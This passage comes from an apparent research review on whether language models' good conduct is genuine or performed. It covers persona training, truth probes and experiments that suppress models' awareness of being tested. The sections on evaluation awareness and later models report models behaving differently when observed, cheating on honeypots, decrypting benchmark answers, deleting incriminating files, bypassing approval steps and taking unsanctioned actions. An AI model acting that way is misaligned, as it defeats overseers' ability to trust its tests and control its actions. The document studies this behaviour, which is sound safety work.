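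Berger and Dung suggest looking for internal states that stay the same when the character changes. They report that Oscar Gilg trained a probe that seems to measure how much a model likes a task. The probe gave high readings for mathematics and low ones for writing a phishing email when the usual assistant was active, but a high reading for phishing when an "evil" character was active. If the probe measures a desire, the desire appears to belong to the character. If all of a model's candidate beliefs and desires changed with the character, that would support the view that only characters have them. This would not make the Assistant's traits unreal, since a model could still realize whichever character was active.

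They also propose a test in which researchers would remove all text by or about characters who would have a certain desire from the training data, train a new model on the rest, and see whether it still behaved as if it had the desire. If it did, imitation of those characters would be a poor explanation for the behaviour. The same test could work for a trait such as honesty, but it would be expensive, and removing all text by or about honest people would leave very little to train on.

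### Two proposed tests

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, sets out a five-part test of whether a model has internalized a worldview. The test requires all of the following:

1. Observation invariance: the model rarely deceives or causes harm, and does so no more often when nothing suggests that anyone is watching.
2. Generalization: this remains true in situations far from the training examples, with nothing in the prompt to remind the model of the worldview.
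3. Coherence of belief and action: the model's measured confidence in the worldview predicts its choices, and changing that confidence through training changes its behaviour.
4. Robustness: the behaviour survives pressure that brings no new evidence, such as rhetoric, incentives, or a different account of what the model is. The model must still accept legitimate correction.
5. Representation: its internal states distinguish it from a model that has only learned to imitate the worldview's language.

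Habdank calls a model that passes the four behavioural parts but not the fifth "behaviorally aligned, but not yet verified". A model that passes all five could still be pretending in a way that current methods fail to detect. The paper reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well the parts work together.

Most of the test also applies to traits. For honesty, researchers could replace confidence in a worldview with the strength of the internal state that supposedly causes honest answers. The test directly checks whether behaviour depends on being observed, and it tests a persona to some extent by offering the model a different account of what it is. None of the five parts specifically tests for a further goal.

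Model C shows why that matters, because it easily passes the test of observation invariance. The worldview Habdank wants to teach would make a model resemble C, since under it our universe is a simulation whose operator sees everything. Habdank recognises that good behaviour that depends on being watched lasts only as long as the model believes in a watcher, so the worldview also gives the model a purpose, humanity's flourishing, and a stake, its own survival. Habdank predicts that a model taught only about the observer would do worse under the pressures in the fourth part. If Habdank is right, that part could expose a model like C, provided someone found an argument that weakened its belief in the observer.

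*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a different control for studies that call models anxious or depressed. The control suits character traits equally well. Schulz and Scheuber worry that a model may show a condition only because its training text describes how people with the condition respond. For a state that researchers have trained into a model's weights, they suggest comparing the model with a "told copy", which is the same model before that training, with either the training examples or a description of the training in its prompt.

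If the copy that was only given a description changes in the same way as the trained model, researchers can't distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reading the description. If it doesn't, training did something the description could not. That conclusion requires evidence from a separate task that the copy can use such a description, because a small model might fail to follow it.

An experiment on people by Olsson and Phelps shows why it can be informative to compare a model trained to have a trait with a copy that is only told to have it. Some participants received a shock after seeing a certain face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that the face meant a shock. All three groups showed the same fear response when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly for them to see consciously, the first two groups still responded, but the group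 that had only been told did not. The copy might likewise match the trained model in ordinary conversation but differ from it under less familiar conditions.

Schulz and Scheuber warn that this control does not rule out a persona. Training can strengthen a character that the model had already learned from text, in a way that describing the character in the prompt would not. They suggest two further tests. Researchers can tell a copy to act as the character and see whether it shows the change, or remove the internal feature that carries the character from the trained model and see whether the change remains. If the change disappeared with the feature, that would show that the trait depends on the persona. Someone who thinks that models realize their personas would expect this dependence and would not call the trait any less real.

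### Do models believe what their characters say?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They used 15 personas from the past, ten of them historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Richard Nixon, and five of them general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed. One for Darwin was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They matched these with 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference in how the model represents them should reflect the persona.

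They gave the personas to two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, by several methods. The lightest were a prompt describing the character and a series of up to 32 biographical questions and answers. They also used ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. The most thorough method was Maiya and colleagues' Open Character Training, with a short constitution for each persona. For comparison, the researchers also produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice. After this training, the Llama model gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none.

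Truth probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements were used to find out what a model represents as true. The probes read the activations at the last token of each new statement, and their scores were then rescaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

They also tested the models' behaviour in two ways. In one test, they presented a false claim as something the model had said and then objected that many experts disagreed, to see whether it would defend the claim. In the other, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. The table gives the main results for Llama. The first two rows concern falsehoods that the persona would have believed. In the last row, the shift covers falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them, while the other two figures cover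 390 false claims in 13 categories, some of them harmless.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Answers that reason from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Qwen showed the same order of shifts, at 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15. It defended 17.3% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 41.6% after Open Character Training and 43% with emergent misalignment.

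After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama identified itself as the persona 98.4% of the time but seemed to hold the persona's false beliefs weakly, giving up most of them when someone objected. Open Character Training instilled the persona more deeply. It also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before, which suggests that the model had taken on some of the persona's ignorance as well as its false beliefs.

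The amount of training does not fully explain why emergent misalignment has a greater effect. Sturgeon and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train a Llama model to be Ada Lovelace on 7,049 examples, the same number as for the misaligned model. The Lovelace model's false beliefs shifted by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the misaligned model's falsehoods in this comparison, and it defended 3.3% of its claims, while the misaligned model defended 45.8%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning points a model at a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes its view of the world. A supporter of persona selection could reply that the prompt told the model to be Lovelace or Darwin, so it could treat the character as a role. The bad medical advice used to train the misaligned model names no character, so training on it would change the Assistant itself.

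Some of the comparisons are less exact than they look in the table. The figure of 0.124 for Open Character Training is described in one place as a simple shift and in another as the difference between falsehoods that the persona would have believed and those it would have rejected. It also comes from layer 30 of Llama, where a separate check found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on statements in chat format. At layer 56, where such a probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time, the difference was 0.201, but that figure came from a probe retrained on each new model. With the original model's probe and scale, the difference fell to 0.04, and with the original probe's direction and a new scale, it rose to 0.39. Open Character Training clearly changed something, but the size of the change depends heavily on how one measures it.

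The 56% for the misaligned model also needs caution. The model stood by false claims at high rates in every category, including harmless ones about geography, so the figure partly measures a general tendency to defend false claims. A refusal to back down doesn't fully explain this tendency, because the model defended just 35% of the true statements it had made.

### Falsehoods that the persona protects

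One result suggests that role-play changes more than a model's words. When Llama took on a persona, through a prompt or fine-tuning, its probe scores fell for every kind of statement, even true ones. But they fell much less for falsehoods the persona would have believed than for those it would have rejected, a pattern Sturgeon and colleagues call selective protection. At layer 56, on the probe's original scale, the difference between the two drops was 0.86 with a prompt and 0.93 after ordinary fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 personas. If role-play affected only the output, scores for both kinds of falsehood should have fallen equally.

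The models' behaviour was selective too. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama defended 14.2% of the falsehoods that its persona would have believed but only 0.5% of the others. After Open Character Training, the figures were 62% and 13.5%.

A persona therefore seems to partly affect how the model handles truth, without making it treat the persona's false beliefs as fully true. After ordinary fine-tuning, those false beliefs scored 0.43 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the persona would also have accepted. The training had added only 0.05 to the false beliefs' score.

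The protection does not require training either. A prompt produced nearly as large a gap as fine-tuning did, so on this measure a described character and a trained one look similar. A proper test would put the training answers in the prompt, but this comparison comes close. That test matters most for Open Character Training, because its effects on behaviour were much larger. Llama could almost certainly use a description, since it identified itself as the persona every time a prompt asked it to.

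The protection might also be due more to the probes than to the models' beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and that the personas' errors are mostly plausible ones. A sentence about the aether is more likely to appear in a conversation with Darwin than in one with a modern assistant. A probe that partly measured likelihood would therefore show selective protection even if the model's beliefs had not changed. The models' greater willingness to defend these claims doesn't rule this out, because someone playing Darwin well would defend what Darwin believed.

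Several checks count against the simplest versions of this doubt. A direction that separates what the persona would have believed from what it would have rejected was almost unrelated to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003, where 0 means perpendicular), so the probe was not just detecting the persona's opinions. For Open Character Training, 61% of the gap on Llama and 78% on Qwen remained after researchers removed the first of these directions from the activations. The probe's scores also predicted which claims the personas would defend after ordinary fine-tuning. They defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. For the misaligned model, however, scores did not predict which claims within a category it would defend. The probes apparently track something that matters to what models do, but nobody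 has shown that it is belief.

### From false beliefs to character

Even a perfect truth probe would measure a model's beliefs, not its traits. A model that had fully absorbed Darwin's physics would be honest in saying that the aether carries light, while one that represented the claim as false and said it anyway might still have Darwin's patience and caution. In the experiment, the fine-tuned models often withdrew the persona's claim when challenged but went on speaking in character.

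Malice is even less closely tied to false belief. A malicious agent need not believe that the Holocaust never happened, and it would usually do more harm with an accurate picture of the world. In the misaligned Llama model, statements denying atrocities moved 0.29 towards "true" on the probe, while statements endorsing violence moved only 0.03 and statements endorsing crime 0.07. Praise for the perpetrators of atrocities moved 0.27, so the shift was not limited to factual claims. But these results are not what one would expect if the probe measured how evil the model had become.

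A shift in belief is still indirect evidence about a trait. If training changes what a model treats as true, uses in its reasoning and defends against objections, it has changed more than how the model speaks, and it may also have changed the causes of other behaviour. The lack of such a shift is weaker evidence that a trait is only performed. A model that keeps its knowledge of modern physics while it plays Darwin might still be internalizing his caution.

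To find out, researchers would have to measure the caution itself. Sturgeon and colleagues tested the trained personas' behaviour with the character's prompt in place, so the model was always playing a part. Researchers could remove the prompt and give the model problems unrelated to Darwin or his century, such as reviewing a budget. If the trained model still hedged its claims and looked for contrary evidence more than the original model did, and a copy given instructions instead of training did not, the training would have produced caution that did not depend on playing Darwin.

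## Internal signs that a model takes itself to be tested

A model might be cautious only while it thinks that someone is testing it, just as it might be cautious only while it plays Darwin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a scenario in which a pharmacy system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. Mythos 5 called this "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be, and decided to raise the alarm but not to intervene itself. Its decision was sensible, but it is unclear what it would have done in a real pharmacy.

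A model's internal or stated recognition that it is in a test is called evaluation awareness. A prompt that says nobody is watching may not remove it, so researchers instead look for a direction in the activations that tracks tests, subtract it, and see whether the model behaves worse. The argument for doing this runs as follows:

1. The model has an internal state that tracks whether it is in a test.
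2. Researchers can suppress this state and change little else.
3. With the state suppressed, the model does what it would do if it did not suspect a test.
4. So the difference that suppression makes to its conduct measures how far its good conduct was performed.

If the argument works, suppression could distinguish model A, which is honest everywhere, from model B, which is honest only when it recognises a test. It might also expose model C, which no prompt could expose because it takes every conversation for a test.

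### Evidence that models represent tests

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for internal signs that a model takes itself to be tested in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues used in 2025. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as coming from a real user and the other as part of a test. The probe's direction is the mean activation for the "real user" prompts minus the mean for the test prompts, so a prompt scores high if its activations lie towards the "real user" end.

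The researchers then tried the probe on 100 real user messages to ChatGPT and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and repeated this with ten different samples. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real message scores higher than a randomly chosen test prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For example, if the real messages score 5 and 2 and the test prompts score 3 and 1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

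In all six models, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores makes the probe look better than it is, though a control with random directions suggested that the separation was not a generic feature of the activations. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to rank benchmark prompts as more like real use than the real messages.

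The models' replies seldom showed the test awareness that the probe detected. Heidari and colleagues collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had another model score each reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of the test). At least 93.9% of every model's replies scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the reply scores stayed between -0.19 and 0.19 at every layer of every model. A correlation of 1 would mean that both scores put the prompts in the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated.

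This correlation is low partly because so many replies scored 0. Even a perfect probe could reach only about 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often, and about 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least. The stronger evidence against the probe is that in four of the six models its best correlation was no higher than a random direction's. The probe was therefore little or no help in predicting whether the model would say, on a given prompt, that it was in a test.

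Steering gave a different result when the researchers pushed four of the models towards the "test" end of the direction as the models answered MASK prompts. The average awareness score rose by up to about 0.2 in the larger Olmo model, 0.7 in the smaller one and 1.5 in the smaller Qwen model. The larger Qwen model responded erratically and often returned nothing. Steering along the direction can therefore make a model talk about tests, but the strongest vectors were about as long as a typical activation, roughly twenty times the strength at which Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards desperation. Pushing the other way did not reliably lower the scores, which were already close to zero. The experiment did not measure whether awareness made the models behave better.

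The Olmo models are useful because copies from several stages of their training are public. The probe could already separate tests from real use in the base models, which had only been pretrained. It did better after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. The probe's direction barely changed after that stage (cosines between the later stages were at least 0.998, compared with 0.72 and 0.83 with the base models). Stated awareness also rose with supervised fine-tuning, from 0.5% to 3.7% of replies in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger.

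A base model has not been trained to act as an assistant, so it has no good assistant behaviour to fake during a test. It presumably distinguishes tests from other text because exam questions differ from conversations, and telling them apart helps it predict what comes next. As with the direction for evil, which also appears early in pretraining, the presence of the representation shows only that the model could use it. Later training may or may not have connected that representation to the assistant's behaviour.

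### Tests, or the style of tests

A probe that separates MASK from ChatGPT conversations may be responding to the style of benchmark questions, since the two sets differ in topic, wording and length. Heidari and colleagues cite Devbunova's warning that prompt format can distort the results of such probes. They reply that they built the direction from pairs that match in style and content and differ only in words that suggest a test or a real user. This makes it unlikely that style dominates the direction but does not rule out its influence. The words "AI evaluator" might evoke formal, carefully worded text, and benchmark prompts would then score as tests because they share that style.

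The steering results count against the simplest version of this doubt, that the probe detects only formality, since steering a model along a direction for formality should make it write formally, not remark that it is in a test. Researchers could test this further by rewriting benchmark questions as hurried messages with spelling mistakes, and real requests as neat exam questions. If the probe then classified the benchmark questions as real and the real requests as tests, it would be detecting style.

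Anthropic's measurements on larger models point to something more than style. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers automated audits, in which one model invents scenarios and questions another. The researchers used a tool that summarises activations in words, and counted the model as aware of being tested in a turn if the summary mentioned a test. It showed this awareness in about 7.6% of its turns, usually without saying so, compared with about 0.3% of some 2,700 turns from real use inside the company. In one audit, a user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused, citing nuclear proliferation, while the summaries of its activations described a safety evaluation.

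For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared these summaries with probes and with the model's own estimate, when asked, of the probability that the conversation was a test. All three were higher in more suspicious scenarios but correlated only weakly with one another. Audits based on real coding sessions scored like real use on the probes but not on the other two measures. Either some of the measures are poor, or a model can register a test in several ways. If it can, the "state that tracks tests" in the first premise is several states, and suppressing one of them may leave the model suspicious.

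### Suppression in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) described suppression experiments that the company has since repeated on newer models. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of tests or support it. Ten were features, meaning components of the activations that an automated method had picked out, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The researchers subtracted one direction at a time while the model worked through honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt it to misbehave.

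| Test | Stated awareness, no steering | Misconduct, no steering | Most misconduct under suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| General honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the general honeypots, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some of these suppressions led to misconduct, usually at a rate of 1–5%. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random features of the same size. This reduced mentions of tests by less and led to no misconduct.

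Even under suppression, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which without any steering misbehaved on about 11% of the general honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, which sometimes made it behave worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests explained some of the improvement during training, but that the model had also improved independently of that awareness.

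The researchers also suppressed directions in 50 audit scenarios. Suppressing some of them made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, but it did not start to pursue harmful goals of its own. In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter and had access to real users' data marked "DO NOT USE". It normally left the data out. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, it used the data and wrote that this violated the policy.

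### Suppression in later models

In April 2026, Anthropic experimented on an early version of Mythos Preview using three directions, built from texts about recognising a test, someone monitoring a model's output, and agents that behave differently when observed. For the controls, the researchers used pairs of sentences unrelated to conduct, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. When they suppressed any of the three directions, the model behaved moderately worse and mentioned tests less often.

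The largest change was that the suppressed model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. It deceived users slightly more, though no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and its power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. It still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

In June, Anthropic repeated the experiment on Mythos 5 at a tenth of the strength, in 200 scenarios chosen partly because the model often mentioned tests in them. The three directions now had quite different effects:

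- Suppressing the direction for behaving differently when observed reduced stated awareness and increased misconduct.
- Suppressing the direction for monitoring increased misconduct, but did not significantly reduce stated awareness.
- Suppressing a direction that contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation had no clear effect on either.

When the first of these was suppressed, Mythos 5 became more likely to accept claims of authority it could not verify and to bypass steps that needed someone's approval. It also cooperated more with misuse. Self-preservation and power-seeking again stayed rare.

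These results do not fully support the argument. If awareness of tests kept the model's conduct good, the directions that reduced awareness most should have been the ones that increased misconduct, but the direction for monitoring did not follow this pattern. The direction with the clearest effect came from texts about agents that change their behaviour under observation, so it may represent deceit as well as tests.

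### Damage and other side effects

A model may behave worse under suppression because the intervention damages it. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance, before a compliance check, to delete files that incriminated it. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. With one direction suppressed, it went through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic acknowledged that the suppression might have impaired the model's reasoning or made it take every available action without considering the ethics.

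The random features are some evidence against general damage, because they caused no misconduct at the same strength. But a random feature probably has little to do with the scenario, while a feature for suspicious content is active in it, so subtracting the suspicious-content feature may disrupt much more of the model's processing. The controls for Mythos 5 were less reassuring, because some that concerned things like trains changed the amount of misconduct about as much as the most effective awareness direction did. The steering was too weak to make the text noticeably worse, but a model can become less cautious and still write fluently.

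A direction that represents being tested may also partly represent ethics. Anthropic thought this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, because the prompts used to find the directions did not mention good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out. Aranguri and Bloom later found that steering with the direction that contrasts a test with a conversation may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and Anthropic saw the same in some of its experiments. A friendlier model might help with a harmful request for reasons unrelated to whether it suspects a test.

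Researchers can look for such effects without steering by checking whether the readings predict conduct. Anthropic took 1,000 replies to honeypots from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among the replies that did not mention a test, readings of the four main features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. This supports a weak natural link between awareness and good conduct, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

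A better control would be to suppress the same directions during ordinary use. Mythos Preview showed signs of awareness that it was being tested in only about 0.3% of those turns, so suppression would have little awareness to remove and should hardly change its behaviour. If its behaviour got worse, suppression would be removing something else. Without this check, the size of the effect is hard to interpret as a measure of how much the model behaves better because it thinks it is being tested. Damage from suppression would inflate that estimate, and any awareness that survived would lower it.

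### What an unsuspecting model would do

Even if suppression removed only the suspicion, the model would still be reading a scenario full of clues that it is in a test, which differs from being in a real situation without such clues. The model might also lose suspicion that it needs in real life. People who attack AI agents forge approvals and invent emergencies, and a careful agent should notice that something is wrong. When suppression makes Mythos 5 accept an approval it cannot verify, the model may have stopped suspecting fraud as well as a test.

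In some scenarios, a model's normal behaviour is not evidence of good character. One audit put Sonnet 4.5 in charge of a mine whose waste was poisoning villages downstream. The model recognised the scenario as a test and declined to play the part. When auditors suppressed its feature for suspicious content, it played along and kept production going while people fell ill. Without this suppression the model never took part in the fiction, so the audit doesn't show whether it would have run the mine any better.

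Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints only during evaluations, so researchers know how it should behave in deployment. According to Heidari and colleagues, changing the model's activations weakened its test-specific behaviour and made its output more like its deployment output. This shows that the method can work, but a simple habit tied to evaluations may be much easier to switch off than whatever makes a model refuse to destroy evidence.

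The third premise also raises the question of whether real emergencies would look like tests to the model. Some audit scenarios are suspicious even when the details are realistic, such as one where an AI agent finds escape instructions left by an earlier copy of itself. If a model would also suspect a test in the real version, its behaviour in the audit is a fair guide to what it would really do, and suppressing its suspicion shows how it would act in a situation that never arises. Anthropic says it cannot yet tell whether real situations would raise the same suspicion, because it lacks a reliable supply of records from ones with comparable stakes.

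Awareness of being tested does not necessarily improve a model's behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often misidentified what a test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the true objective or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

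Recognising a test can also encourage cheating. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity challenge. Suppressing awareness might well improve a model's conduct in cases like the BrowseComp ones, so researchers cannot assume whether it will make conduct better or worse.

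### Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, as the same model with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how the company measured the model's awareness of tests. An investigator with access to internal readouts reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

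cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how awareness changes the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. This objection is sound. A model might respond to a suspected test by being more careful, by refusing to take part, by playing along with a harmful request because it seems fictional, or by looking for the answer key. Each of these would count towards the 43%, but only the first would make the model look better than it is. The figure also depends on a judge's reading of the evidence, whereas a suppression experiment at least intervenes to see what happens.

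The objection that the prevalence of awareness is also unclear has some force, because scores from 2 to 5 can mean that a model was aware of a test but that this did not affect its behaviour. Such transcripts fall outside the 43%, so the share with some awareness could be considerably higher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already listed as a limitation of the company's safety case that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

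*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures the direction and size of the effect of adding one line to the top of a prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The experiment used only one environment, a honeypot in which the models often took a forbidden shortcut.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
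|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths and hardly affected Fable 5.1's. Since peralice changed only the prompt, damage to the activations cannot explain the difference. But the line describes the benchmark as measuring behaviour, which hints at the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen found that knowing the objective matters more than knowing that there is a test. Fable 5.2 may also have inferred from the line that the shortcut was against the rules. Testing a line about a benchmark that measures speed would help separate these explanations. The 34% may not be the rate at which Fable 5.2 would cheat in real use, because the model may have suspected a test without being told.

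peralice calls the results very tentative, having chosen the line because it seemed the most telling change in earlier work, and withdrew an original title that called the model paranoid. Other observations in the same post suggest why the result still matters. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, however, it did cheat, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5 did. A model that had simply become more honest should have improved on both kinds of task.

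### Which kinds of performance this evidence reaches

Suppression and added lines provide the most direct evidence on whether good behaviour stops when a model takes itself to be unobserved. Taking the general honeypots at face value, at most about nine in a hundred of Sonnet 4.5's good responses depended on the suppressed directions, so its good conduct can't be called independent of tests or all for show. Fable 5.2's restraint in peralice's environment depended much more on a sign that someone was measuring it.

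A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested is not necessarily pretending. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Drivers might speed up if either a speed camera or a speed limit sign were removed, but only the camera threatens them with a fine. Good conduct that needs such a reminder is still performed compliance as defined earlier, because it depends on representing a test. To find out whether awareness works as a reminder, researchers could suppress it and remind the model of its principles without mentioning tests. If good conduct returned, the model would have needed the reminder more than the belief that it was being tested.

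The evidence is less informative about whether good conduct serves a further goal, such as avoiding retraining. If awareness of being tested were restraining a secret ambition, suppressing that awareness should have led the models to seek power or protect themselves. Mostly they complied more with bad requests. This counts somewhat against a hidden agenda, but only against one that the scenarios gave the models a chance to pursue, and only if suppression removed their suspicion. Model C would show no sign of a hidden agenda if it still suspected a test in some other way.

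Suppressing Mythos 5's awareness of being tested affected how well its actions matched its reasoning, though this does not test whether a model says what it represents as true. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noted a concern and then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its answer. Anthropic takes this to suggest that awareness of being tested does more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them. A user would call the resulting answer less honest, even though the model still seems to have understood the problem.

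These experiments also cannot settle whether the assistant is a part that the model plays. In Sonnet 4.5's audits, suppressing the model's representation of the contrast between fictional and real scenarios was among the changes that increased misconduct most, so some of the model's good behaviour may have depended on taking a scenario for fiction. But the assistant was what took the scenario for fiction, and it was still what answered after researchers suppressed that idea.

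## Internal goals and the reasons that actually move a model

Models showed little sign of having their own goals when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested. Researchers could also look for goals directly in a model's activations, but a model represents many goals that it does not have.

### Representing a goal and having one

A model that reads a detective story may represent the murderer's aim of escaping without sharing it, much as a human reader does. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models infer and represent the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author. A goal that a probe finds in the activations may therefore belong to an author, a character or a user rather than to the model.

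A goal is the model's own only if the state that represents it does a goal's work, which has three parts:

- It selects means. The model takes a step because the step leads to the goal, and drops it when it no longer does.
- It persists. If something blocks one route, the model looks for another.
- It makes a difference. If researchers alter the state, the model's steps change to suit the new goal.

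Suppose an agent fetches a key and unlocks a door. If its goal is to get through the door, it should ignore the key when the door is already open, look for another way through when the key is missing, and stop pursuing both the key and the door if researchers give it a different goal. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024) developed a formal definition of intention from the similar idea that an agent's intentions depend on its reasons for choosing as it does. They used the definition to infer the intentions of language models from behaviour alone.

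A model can represent a goal without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examines messages whose senders want something they don't literally ask for, as when someone who needs medicine tonight asks whether a pharmacy is still open. Probes could read the sender's intent from the models' activations, but the models did not act on it by default. They did when steered along a closely related direction.

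Andreas's account also implies that a model's representation of an author's aims can shape what the model writes next, as people's own aims shape their writing. If a model continues the murderer's diary, its representation of the murderer's aim to escape helps determine the words. Researchers therefore can't tell from a state's content whose goal it is, and have to find out what the state is doing at the time.

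### Williams's five marks of intention

In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams compares two kinds of internal state in language models with five features that philosophers associate with intention. Intentions are more settled than desires. Someone can want both to eat a cake and to lose weight, but someone who intends to eat the cake has decided to do it.

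The first kind is the function vector, a compact representation of a task. If a model reads "rich, poor, young, old, up", it will probably continue with "down", because the task is to find opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), found that a few of a model's components carry this representation. When researchers insert the vector while the model reads only the word "common", the model answers "rare".

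The second kind is the output feature, which makes a particular output more likely. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Before Claude began writing it, a feature for "rabbit" became active. The feature influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it, and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

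| Mark | What it requires | Williams's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state brings about what it represents | Some evidence for both kinds of state |
| Distality | It can concern later actions as well as immediate ones | Fairly strong, within limits |
| Abstraction | It can leave details open | Fairly strong, within limits |
| Planning | It shapes the choice of means and other intentions | Fairly strong for output features |
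| Commitment | It settles on one option and resists reconsideration | The weakest of the five |

The evidence for directive function depends partly on what "function" means. Both kinds of state cause the outputs they represent, but some philosophers say that a state has a function only if some process selected it for that effect, as evolution selected hearts for pumping blood. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text that already exists, so a state's power to produce text might be a side effect. The same state may only describe the task while a model reads a prompt, then begin to direct the output once the model starts writing.

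Later work weakens the case that function vectors are abstract. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A person who intends to give opposites, by contrast, has the same intention in both formats. The paper also identified separate "concept vectors" that varied less with the format.

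Williams doubts that the model commits itself, since features for other endings, such as "habit", were active alongside "rabbit" and also influenced the line. The model assigns each possible word a probability, and a separate step picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt might usually produce "rabbit" and occasionally "habit". Williams concludes that these features bias the outcome without settling it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, draws the stronger conclusion that language models lack the commitment that moral responsibility requires.

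Friedman and Duede (2026) reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that people committed to plan A often carry it out in a way that leaves plan B available, so plan B affects what they do even if they never adopt it. Similarly, "habit" can influence the line even if the model is committed to "rabbit".

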